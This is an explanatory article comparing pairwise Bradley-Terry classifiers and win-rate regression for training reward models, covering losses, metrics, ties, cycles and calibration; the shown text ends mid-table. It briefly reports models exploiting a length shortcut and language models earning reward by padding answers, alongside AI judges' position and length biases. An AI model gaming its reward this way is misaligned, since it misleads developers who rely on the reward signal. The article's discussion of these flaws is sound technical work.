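# Win-rate regression and pairwise classification for training reward models

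## What are the two ways to learn a score from pairwise preferences?

A reward model takes one output of an AI system, such as a summary or a chatbot's answer, and returns a score for how good people (or an AI judge in their place) would find it. Developers use the score to rank outputs, filter out bad ones and train the system that produces them. Most reward models learn from pairwise annotations, which record which of two outputs is better. These labels contain no scores, so the training method has to produce them. A pairwise classifier learns to predict which output of a pair won. Win-rate regression first computes each output's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, then trains a model to predict the win rate from the output alone.

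The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as points in a video game, but a task like summarization has no built-in reward. People could score every output during training, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that this would be far too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Using a reward model, the researchers needed human judgments on less than 1% of the agent's interactions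 with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviors such as a backflip.

### Comparing and rating

If annotators scored each item out of ten, learning the score would be plain regression. Researchers usually ask for comparisons instead because they expect more reliable answers. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which trains summarizers on human feedback, gives this reason for having raters compare two summaries. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors compared two clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

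*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Participants were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. The numerical answers were then converted into orderings so that errors could be counted in both groups. Comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the orderings from numerical estimates, and the median time was 84 seconds for comparisons and 305 for estimates. For advertising taglines, the error rates were closer, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for numerical answers. Taglines have no true score, so "error" there meant disagreement between participants.

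This result is slightly surprising because scores can be turned into an order but not recovered from one, so they should be at least as informative. Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two things without first scoring each one. Each comparison still carries less information than a score, since it gives only one bit, while a mark from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible values. In their theoretical analysis, comparisons are therefore better only when they have low enough noise.

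More recent studies with experts mostly found the same. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had practicing lawyers judge legal drafts that a language model had written at three deliberate levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scores on a detailed rubric, and took less than half the time. But the rubric was a checklist of criteria, so the gap may be weak evidence about a single overall score. Zhao, Lin and colleagues matched the two methods more closely in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where the same experts rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. But the comparisons gave only an order in arbitrary units, and the researchers needed the ratings to put that order on a scale from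 1 to 5.

A comparison may also measure something different from a rating. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators saw two responses together and gave each a mark from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 cases, the order of these marks was inconsistent with ratings collected one response at a time, perhaps because annotators attend to different qualities when they see both responses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that an AI judge's bias toward a response's position or length is more likely to appear in comparisons, and that the resulting preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

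### Four summaries

Suppose an annotator reads a restaurant review and four summaries of it, A, B, C and D, and compares all six pairs of summaries. With $N$ items there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the labeling work grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The annotator prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D, so the preferences contain no cycles or ties.

A pairwise classifier trains on six examples, one for each comparison:

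| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| A and B | A is better |
| A and C | A is better |
| A and D | A is better |
| B and C | B is better |
| B and D | B is better |
| C and D | C is better |

For win-rate regression, the developer first counts wins. Lin and Ma (2024), in *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews*, did this with summaries of restaurant reviews, using GPT-3.5 as the judge of which was more attractive. They define the win rate of item $i$ as

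$$w_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_{ij},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons that the item takes part in, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if item $i$ beat item $j$ and 0 otherwise. Here $M$ is 3 for every summary. B won two of its three comparisons, so its win rate is 2/3. The training set shrinks to four examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 |
| D | 0 |

Each input is now a single summary, and the data no longer includes its opponents. For example, the target for B doesn't show that its one loss was to A. Each target is based on only three comparisons, so a single mistaken label would change two of the targets by 1/3.

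### The two losses

To train on the six pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that every item has a positive strength $p_i$ and that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $p_i = e^{s_i}$, so that the score $s_i$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ gives

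$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The symbol $i \succ j$ means that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

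In a reward model a neural network computes the score from the item (and the prompt, if there is one). A Siamese network, the usual form of pairwise classifier, runs both items through the same network. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(s_{\text{win}}^{(k)} - s_{\text{lose}}^{(k)}\right),$$

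where $N$ is now the number of labeled pairs and the two scores belong to the winner and the loser of pair $k$.

A half-trained network might score the summaries A = 2.0, B = 0.4, C = 0.6 and D = −1.0, which wrongly ranks C above B. For the pair A and B, the lead is 1.6, the probability of the observed choice is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. For B and C, the lead is −0.2, the probability is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. The average loss over all six pairs is 0.28, and B and C account for almost half of the total. That pair also gets the strongest correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the lead is $-(1-\sigma)$, which is close to zero when the preferred summary already has a large lead.

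The loss can also account for ties and mistakes in real labels. When an annotator judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues gave each clip a label of 0.5. They also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however large the difference in quality.

The loss for win-rate regression needs no theory of choice. The network returns a predicted win rate $f(x_i)$ for item $x_i$, and training minimizes the squared error

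$$L_{\text{win}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - w_i\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of items, four in the example.

Squared error reaches its minimum, zero, when the predictions are exactly 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The cross-entropy loss on the six pairs has no minimum, because no label in this example contradicts another. Once the scores put all four summaries in the right order, doubling every score doubles every lead and lowers the loss, and this can be repeated indefinitely. In practice, contradictory labels or ending training early keeps the scores finite.

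After training, however, both models take one item and return one number. The pairwise classifier can do this even though it trained only on pairs. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes this to the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that the preference depends on the quality of each image separately and not on any interaction between the two. Some other pairwise models drop this assumption and read both items together, so they cannot score an item on its own.

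### Accuracy and RMSE

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that a model's scores put in the annotated order. Root mean square error, or RMSE, is here the typical distance between predicted and observed win rates:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-w_i\right)^2}.$$

Suppose a model predicts win rates of 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for D. It orders five of the six pairs correctly and misses B and C, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Its errors are 0.1 for A, 0.267 for B, 0.167 for C and 0.1 for D. Their squares average 0.0297, and the square root of that is an RMSE of 0.17. (A real evaluation would of course use summaries from outside the training set.)

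Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among annotators usually keeps the highest achievable accuracy well under 100%. For instance, the best model in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) has an accuracy of 0.74 at predicting which tutor's reply people prefer. RMSE depends on the predicted values, so a model that predicted 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 would order all six pairs correctly and still have a large RMSE. Lin and Ma report both measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on new pairs, their calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) and their effect on the system they train. It advises against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

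### Win rates of whole systems

"Win rate" more commonly means how often one system's answers beat another's. For example, if a judge compares a new chatbot's answers with an old one's on 1,000 prompts and prefers the new chatbot's answer 620 times, the new chatbot has a win rate of 62% against the old one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense. The system in that paper draws $N$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its win rate is the probability that the answer it keeps beats an answer from a chosen reference system, averaged over prompts.

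That figure describes a system and changes with the reference system. It doesn't score individual answers, because each of the new chatbot's 1,000 answers was compared with one other answer and either won or lost. In win-rate regression, the win rate always describes one item, such as summary B, compared with other items.

### What developers use

The Bradley-Terry loss remains the usual choice. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the objective as the most common, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats it as the standard design. The loss is also used outside chatbots. Petukhova and Kochmar use it for tutoring, and Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's preferences about how a simulated robot should move.

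Much of this is due to convenience, since the labels go into the loss as the annotators gave them and the computation takes a few lines of code. Few people defend the model as a faithful account of human judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences never form a cycle, a single number captures quality, only the difference between two scores matters, and labels don't depend on one another or on who the annotator was. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

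Some developers create preference pairs even when they already have numerical ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a reward model whose developers converted GPT-4's numerical ratings into preference pairs and trained on them with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper describes the evidence for such conversions as mixed. Win-rate regression instead converts pairs into numbers.

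## How does a Siamese network learn from pairs, and where does it go wrong?

In *Are You Convinced?* (2019), Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues at IBM built a Siamese network to pick the more convincing of two pieces of evidence on a debate topic, such as whether to legalize same-sex marriage. They trained it on pairwise annotations but wanted a score for each piece on its own, because ranking a long list by scores is much easier than comparing every pair.

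### From two texts to one score

Gleize and colleagues call each copy of the network a leg. Each leg takes one text and returns two numbers, a convincingness score $C$ and a dummy output $D$. The legs share all their parameters, so a text gets the same score whichever side of the pair it is on.

Training ignores the dummy output. For a pair of texts $i$ and $j$, a softmax turns the two convincingness scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

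$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}} = \sigma(C_i - C_j).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $C$ as the score, and training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss. A Siamese network with a softmax on top is therefore the same method as a Bradley-Terry reward model. The main change since 2019 is the network used for each leg. Gleize and colleagues used a small recurrent network, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes reward models with between 350 million and 70 billion parameters.

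After training, the user has one text and wants one number, but a softmax needs at least two inputs. Gleize and colleagues fill the gap with the dummy output of the same leg:

$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{e^{C_k}}{e^{C_k}+e^{D_k}} = \sigma(C_k - D_k).$$

The dummy can be a constant. The final score then rises with $C$, so it ranks texts in the same order as $C$ does. With a dummy of 0, a text with $C = 2$ scores 0.88. As a win rate, this could only mean an 88% chance of beating an imaginary text with $C = 0$, which never appeared in training.

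A dummy that varies between texts is riskier. If it is an untrained output of the network, its random weights act on features that differ between texts, so $D$ varies and can change the ranking arbitrarily.

### RankNet

The training procedure comes from web search. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked et al., 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that learned to order search results at Microsoft. Some earlier methods had tried to predict each document's grade, such as "good match" or "excellent match". Burges and colleagues considered this unnecessarily hard, since users see only the order of the results, not the grades.

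RankNet applies this loss to pairs of documents. In each training step, it processes one document and stores the intermediate values, then does the same for the other. The update to the shared weights is proportional to the difference between the two documents' gradients, which pushes the preferred document's score up and the other one's down. The RankNet paper compares this to a 1993 "Siamese" network, which also shared its weights but measured how similar its two inputs were.

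Burges and colleagues also explain why the trained model should score documents one at a time. Their data had up to 1,000 documents for each query. Scoring 1,000 documents takes 1,000 runs of the network, whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500.

Gleize and colleagues' network uses the same loss as RankNet and differs mainly in how it treats the score afterwards, so it is unsurprising that the two performed comparably in the paper's initial experiments. Gleize and colleagues distinguish their network from RankNet because it outputs a probability, which they say people can understand more easily.

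### Results, and the length shortcut

Gleize and colleagues tested their network on two sets of pairs. The UKP pairs come from an existing corpus of arguments posted on debate websites. They built the other set themselves, with 5,697 pairs of evidence sentences from Wikipedia on almost 70 topics. The test topics in both sets didn't appear in training. The table gives the share of pairs that each method judged correctly.

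| Method | UKP pairs | Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer text | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian process preference learning | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process classifier | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Siamese network | 0.81 | 0.73 |

On the UKP pairs, the network tied with the best earlier method and beat the length rule by only four percentage points. The network also ranked single arguments, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 and a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with reference scores that the corpus's creators had derived from the pairs. Length alone reached 0.33 and 0.62. Spearman's coefficient depends only on the order of the scores, while Pearson's also depends on their spacing. Length therefore orders the arguments nearly as well as the network does, but it matches the spacing of the reference scores less closely.

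If a network can do this well by measuring length, training does little to make it learn anything else from the data. To remove this shortcut, the Wikipedia set includes only pairs of sentences whose lengths differ by at most 30% of the shorter one, which makes the length rule almost useless. The network's accuracy of 0.73 on this set is lower than on the UKP pairs but much more impressive, since it is 20 points above the length rule and 6 points above the best alternative.

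To test whether a network trained on length-matched pairs still works when lengths differ, Gleize and colleagues labeled another 458 pairs with larger differences in length. The network's accuracy on these pairs was 0.69. This is a modest drop, and they conclude that the network generalizes well enough.

Length is sometimes a valid signal, however. The annotators of the UKP pairs gave reasons for their choices, and the most common was that the better argument had more details, facts or examples. On the pairs where this was the only reason, the network made more errors than the length rule, but it made fewer where the reason was presentation or relevance.

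Penalizing length directly, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for reward models, has the same problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains language models to argue about moral questions, subtracts a penalty proportional to how many standard deviations an answer's length is above its group's average. This prevents the model from earning reward through padding, but it also lowers the reward for answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

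### Scores without a zero

A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, which doesn't affect ranking but is a problem for any use that depends on the values. For example, the half-trained scores for the four restaurant summaries are A = 2.0, B = 0.4, C = 0.6 and D = −1.0. With a constant dummy of 0, the final outputs are 0.88, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.27, and their RMSE against the win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 is 0.22. Adding 3 to every score changes the outputs to 0.99, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.88 and raises the RMSE to 0.56, but leaves the training loss and pairwise accuracy unchanged. This matters whenever a Siamese network's outputs are compared with win rates, as in Lin and Ma's work on copywriting.

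The usual fix is to choose the zero point of the scores after training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, shifts them all so that answers written by the human labelers have an average score of 0.

A single shift isn't always enough, because reward models usually train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this is a problem when combining several reward models by, say, taking the lowest of their scores, since the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest constant for that prompt. The paper adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. But it does this to a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones alike, so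 the scores still don't show which prompt received better answers.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, instead sets the zero during fitting. He adds a "phantom player" with a fixed strength of 0 and gives every real competitor a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss against it. The phantom resembles the dummy output in Gleize and colleagues' network, but it takes part in the fitting, so all other strengths are estimated relative to it.

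None of these methods makes a score equal to a win rate. To recalibrate the scores as win rates, a developer could use some items with known win rates to fit a curve such as $\sigma(as+b)$, where $s$ is the score and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. If $a$ is positive, recalibration keeps the order of the items, so it can reduce RMSE but can't change pairwise accuracy.

### Scores that grow without limit

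The six comparisons of the restaurant summaries had no finite best-fitting scores, because no label contradicted another. Glickman gives the general condition, dating from 1957, for Bradley-Terry scores to be finite. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. A single item that never loses breaks this condition. If player A beats player B five times out of five, the best-fitting probability that A wins is 1 and the best-fitting lead is infinite, although five games are not enough to rule out a win for B.

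This can also put items in the wrong order. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three items with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of items 1 and 2 but only one comparison of items 1 and 3. Item 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, its fitted score is infinitely far above item 1's. A system that picks the highest-scoring item will then pick item 3, which is worse than item 1. The other 1,000 comparisons don't help because they contain no information about item 3.

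The example exaggerates the danger for a neural network. In the example, each item's score can be adjusted independently, but a network computes all scores with shared weights, so one label can't easily send one score to infinity. Zhu and colleagues still argue that the same mechanism explains why a reward model's loss on new data can rise after a single pass through the training set.

Most remedies add some evidence that the items are equal. Glickman's "pseudo-games" give both members of every pair $\delta$ extra wins against each other, where $\delta$ is usually a small fraction. In the example of the five games, A's estimated chance of winning becomes

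$$\frac{5+\delta}{5+2\delta},$$

which is 0.92 when $\delta$ is 0.5. To choose $\delta$, one can ask how strongly a single win should count. A value of 0.5 means that a player with one win and no losses against an opponent has a 75% chance of winning again, and a value of 1/98 means 99%. The phantom player also keeps scores finite, as does a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared scores to the loss. Near zero all three have almost the same effect. For large scores, the phantom player's penalty grows only in proportion to the score, while the ridge penalty grows with its square.

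Two recent papers apply the same idea to language models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses a prior that pulls each argument's strength towards a neutral value, so undefeated arguments don't get extreme scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving too far from a prior and proves that the best-fitting preference probability then stays below 1.

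Zhu and colleagues change the labels instead. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label towards the model's current prediction, so a label of 1 might become 0.9. In their analysis, pairs with many comparisons still get accurate probabilities, while a pair with one comparison has little influence.

### The same item in many pairs

To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT researchers asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because it could update its weights up to eight times on the same answer.

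*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* stopped the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training batch and averaging their losses. The network then processes each of the nine answers only once, which saves computation, and makes one update from all 36 differences between their scores. This also greatly improved accuracy on new data. Lambert adds that without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would have six times as much influence on the loss as a prompt with four, because it produces more pairs.

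Win-rate regression avoids this repetition without special batching, because each answer is a single training example.

### Majority labels

Gleize and colleagues had ten people label each pair and kept a pair only if at least 60% of them agreed. A pair that split them six to four then got the same label as a unanimous one, and closer splits disappeared from the data. The labels were far from unanimous overall. The average agreement between two labelers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. IBM's in-house experts reached only 0.38. (The majority preferences were still very orderly, with cycles in only about 1% of the triples where all three pairs had labels.)

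The cross-entropy loss doesn't require this simplification. Burges and colleagues already defined it for any target probability and suggested measuring the target by asking several people about each pair. If $z$ is the share who prefer item $i$, the loss is

$$-z\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)-(1-z)\log\sigma(s_j-s_i).$$

When seven out of ten people prefer $i$, the loss is lowest when $i$'s score leads by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the label were instead 1, for the majority's choice, the loss would keep falling as the lead grew. Using the actual split as the label therefore also keeps scores from growing without limit, at least for pairs on which people disagree.

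Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this to a single annotator who can answer "slightly better" or "the same". They cite Llama 3, whose developers collected four strengths of preference but treated the two strongest as equal and discarded the rest. They propose turning each answer into a number between 0 and 1. For this to work, the numbers must match the population's preferences on average, so they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

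They tested this by training two small language models as reward models, with five runs for each type of label. On RewardBench, a separate test set, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 0.767 with binary labels to 0.802 with three levels, 0.810 with five, and 0.819 with exact probabilities. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 0.824 with binary labels to 0.858 with either three or five levels. Gains on data similar to the training set were under one percentage point.

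The results would probably be worse with human annotators. A much larger reward model generated all the labels, which were sampled to match its probabilities on average. Human annotators may use "slightly better" in different ways, and no instruction can guarantee that they will mean 75%.

The evidence on ties is weaker. Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs the same. Raising the share from zero to 25% changed accuracy on RewardBench from 0.766 to 0.767 for Llama and from 0.832 to 0.849 for Gemma. At 50%, both models were slightly less accurate than with no ties. Burges and colleagues also found almost no difference on artificial data, with an accuracy of 0.690 without ties and 0.688 with them.

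Ties did strongly affect the size of the predicted probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's cross-entropy loss on held-out data fell from 6.48 to 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. A loss of 6.48 means that the model was often extremely confident and wrong. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pushes the model to keep some scores close together. This matters to users who need calibrated probabilities, but hardly to those who only need a ranking.

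Another approach is to model ties explicitly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, which adds a parameter $\nu$ greater than 1:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}}.$$

If $\nu$ is 1.5 and the scores are equal, each item wins 40% of the time and 20% of comparisons are ties. Liu and colleagues think this is needlessly complicated for reward models, since it adds a parameter to tune and a reward model doesn't have to predict how often ties happen.

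### Reading both items together

All of these remedies keep the two legs separate until the final comparison. A joint classifier combines information about both items before making a prediction, so it can account for how they differ. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs while training a system that generates driving videos, which needed a reward model to judge how realistic the vehicles looked.

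Their video generator relies on guidance images, and they found that vehicles look worse when it receives fewer. So instead of using human labels, they generated each scene with a guidance image for every frame, every second frame and every fourth frame, cropped out the vehicles, and labeled the crop from the version with more guidance as the better one in each pair.

Both reward models used the same frozen image encoder. One scored each crop separately and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other joined the features of the two crops in both orders and passed each version through a small network, which gave the outputs $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$. Its prediction was

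$$P(1 \succ 2)=\sigma\left(\frac{s_{12}-s_{21}}{2}\right).$$

Subtracting the output for one order from the output for the other guarantees that swapping the crops changes a probability of, say, 0.8 to 0.2, so the order of presentation can't bias the result. The joint classifier was correct on 95% of test pairs, compared with 91% for separate scores.

This comparison has a flaw that may exaggerate the gain. Zhang and colleagues limited each separate score to between 0 and 1, so two scores could differ by at most 1 and the model could never predict a preference with a probability above 0.73. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model has no such limit. The limited model can still order pairs correctly, but even the easiest pairs keep a loss of at least 0.31, which could distort training. The labels also came from one artificial kind of damage, along with some added blur and distortion, so the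 result may not carry over to human preferences.

Earlier work on arguments doesn't show the same advantage. Two older models that could only compare pairs had accuracies of 0.76 and 0.78 on the UKP data, below the 0.81 of Gleize and colleagues' Siamese network. They also differed from it in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in accuracy either.

The amount of computation that joint classification needs is easier to establish. Zhang and colleagues generate 16 videos for each scene. For each vehicle in each frame, separate scoring needs 16 scores, while the joint classifier needs 120 comparisons. Their design keeps this manageable because the large image encoder processes each crop only once, and only the small network on top runs for every pair. A language model that reads two full answers together has to process both again for every comparison.

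A joint classifier can't score a single item, so Zhang and colleagues compute each video's win rate, the share of the other 15 videos in its group that it beats. They count a win only if its predicted probability is above 0.85. The win rate is valid only within that group of 16, so a mediocre video can have a high win rate if the other 15 are bad.

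## How are win rates computed and used as training targets?

A win rate depends on the other items in the comparison, so developers first decide which items to group together. Lin and Ma grouped summaries by the aspect of the restaurant they described, such as its dishes. Habernal and Gurevych grouped arguments by debate and stance to build the UKP corpus for *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016). They compared an argument for compulsory physical education only with other arguments for it, to limit the influence of the annotators' own opinions. Gleize and colleagues took the UKP pairs in their tests from this corpus.

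Grouping also removes rating differences unrelated to the items. Suppose annotators dislike a topic and would rate every argument about it two points too low. Lee and colleagues show that if the model can't represent this offset, regression on the ratings can leave an error that more data doesn't remove. Training on differences between answers to the same prompt cancels the offset. Win rates cancel it before training starts, because they average exactly 1/2 in any group where every item is compared with every other item once. They also remove any real difference in average quality between groups.

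### From comparisons to win rates

Items should be split into training and test sets before they are compared. Otherwise a training item could be compared with a test item, and its training target would contain part of the test result. Lin and Ma split their summaries 7:1:2 for training, validation and testing, and had GPT-3.5 compare summaries only within the same set. This reduces the number of possible comparisons. For example, 100 items form 4,950 pairs, but sets of 70, 10 and 20 form only 2,650 in total. Each test item then has 19 possible opponents, while each training item has 69, so the test win rates are noisier.

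Habernal and Gurevych avoided this loss by training on 31 topics and testing on the 32nd, so every argument kept all its comparisons. This split is also a harder test, because the model has seen no arguments on the test topic.

Developers collecting comparisons need to keep the order of presentation from affecting the result. Habernal and Gurevych shuffled the order and had five people label each pair. *RoVRM* (2024), which trains reward models for answers about images, has GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and uses only the verdicts that agree. The paper does this to compare whole systems, but the same precaution works for single items.

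Some comparisons end in ties. An item with four wins, four ties and two losses could have any of three win rates:

- 0.67, if ties don't count as comparisons, as in *RoVRM*'s formula.
- 0.60, if a tie counts as half a win.
- 0.40, if a tie counts as a loss for both items, which is what Lin and Ma's formula literally implies.

Counting a tie as half a win is usually the best choice, because it keeps the group's average at 1/2 and uses the evidence that the item is about as good as four of its opponents. Developers can also forbid ties, as Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019) did in *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*. They told annotators to consider coherence and writing quality when two passages seemed equally convincing.

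Win rates can be calculated even when the comparisons contain cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has a win rate of 1/2. Lin and Ma still removed cycles from GPT-3.5's answers, and Habernal and Gurevych removed them from one version of the UKP corpus. Habernal and Gurevych added pairs one at a time, starting with those that had the most reliable labels, and skipped any pair that would complete a cycle. From an average of 529 pairs per topic, they discarded 26 for unreliable labels, 103 as ties and 35 because of cycles. Adding the least reliable pairs first would have increased the number discarded because of cycles to 60, which suggests that many cycles come from annotation errors.

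But removing cycles can also create an order that doesn't exist. Deleting C's win over A from the example changes the win rates from 1/2 each to 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. If the three items are equally good, the new targets are much worse. Potash and colleagues instead discarded every group of passages that contained a cycle. In their experiments, this worked better than discarding individual pairs on which annotators disagreed.

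An item's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If several people judge each pair, the developer can count either majority decisions or individual votes. An item that beats each of three opponents by three votes to two has a win rate of 1 by majorities and 0.6 by votes. Win rates based on votes are usually better training targets because they reflect how close the results were.

Finally, a model learns to predict the win rate from the item. Its output should stay between 0 and 1, but a network with a linear output could predict a win rate of 1.2. In *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) kept predictions in this range for several sets of argument scores by ending their network with a logistic function. They also gave the network the topic along with the argument, as Lin and Ma's model receives the aspect along with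 the summary.

### Cross-entropy and squared error

Squared error is the obvious loss for a numerical target, but cross-entropy also works and lets a developer skip calculating win rates. If item $i$ took part in $M_i$ comparisons, it can appear in the training data $M_i$ times, labeled 1 for each win and 0 for each loss. The network predicts the probability $f_i$ that the item won, without seeing the opponent.

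Since $f_i$ is the same each time, the wins and losses can be added up. There are $M_iw_i$ wins and $M_i(1-w_i)$ losses, so

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{M_i}\left[v_{ij}\log f_i+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-f_i)\right]
=M_i\left[-w_i\log f_i-(1-w_i)\log(1-f_i)\right].$$

The left side is the cross-entropy on individual labels, and the right side is the cross-entropy on the win rate, weighted by the number of comparisons. They are equal for every prediction, so they have the same minimum, even when one network with shared weights scores all the items. For a single item, setting the derivative to zero gives $f_i=w_i$.

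For example, summary B won two of its three comparisons. If the network predicts 0.6, the total loss on the separate labels is $-2\log 0.6-\log 0.4$, or 1.94. The loss on the win rate is a third of that, 0.646. Both losses are lowest at a prediction of 2/3, where the total on the separate labels is 1.91. Neither reaches zero, because no single prediction fits both a win and a defeat.

The win-rate version is more convenient because the network processes each item once instead of $M_i$ times. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) similarly combined repeated labels of each pair of translations by using the share of votes as the target of a Bradley-Terry loss.

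Squared error has a similar property:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M_i}(f_i-v_{ij})^2=M_i(f_i-w_i)^2+M_iw_i(1-w_i).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so training on separate wins and losses is again minimized by the same predictions as training on win rates weighted by $M_i$. A network flexible enough to fit every item exactly would give the same predictions with either loss.

Real networks can't do this, so the choice of loss affects which errors they correct first. Suppose $f=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the network's raw output. For one comparison, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is $f-w$, and the slope of the squared error is $2(f-w)f(1-f)$. If the prediction $f$ is 0.99 and the win rate $w$ is 0.5, the slopes are 0.49 and about 0.01. Squared error therefore hardly corrects an extreme prediction, even when it is badly wrong.

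The losses also differ when predictions are nearly right. Cross-entropy then grows approximately as

$$\frac{(f-w)^2}{2w(1-w)},$$

so a small error at a win rate of 0.9 costs almost three times as much as the same error at 0.5. This makes sense statistically because extreme win rates have less sampling noise. Squared error gives both errors the same cost, as RMSE does, so it is the more direct choice for a developer who wants a low RMSE.

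### Sampling noise

An observed win rate estimates an item's true probability $p$ of beating a random opponent from its group. With $M$ independent comparisons, the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/M$. The table shows the estimate's standard deviation, the square root of this variance.

| Comparisons | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
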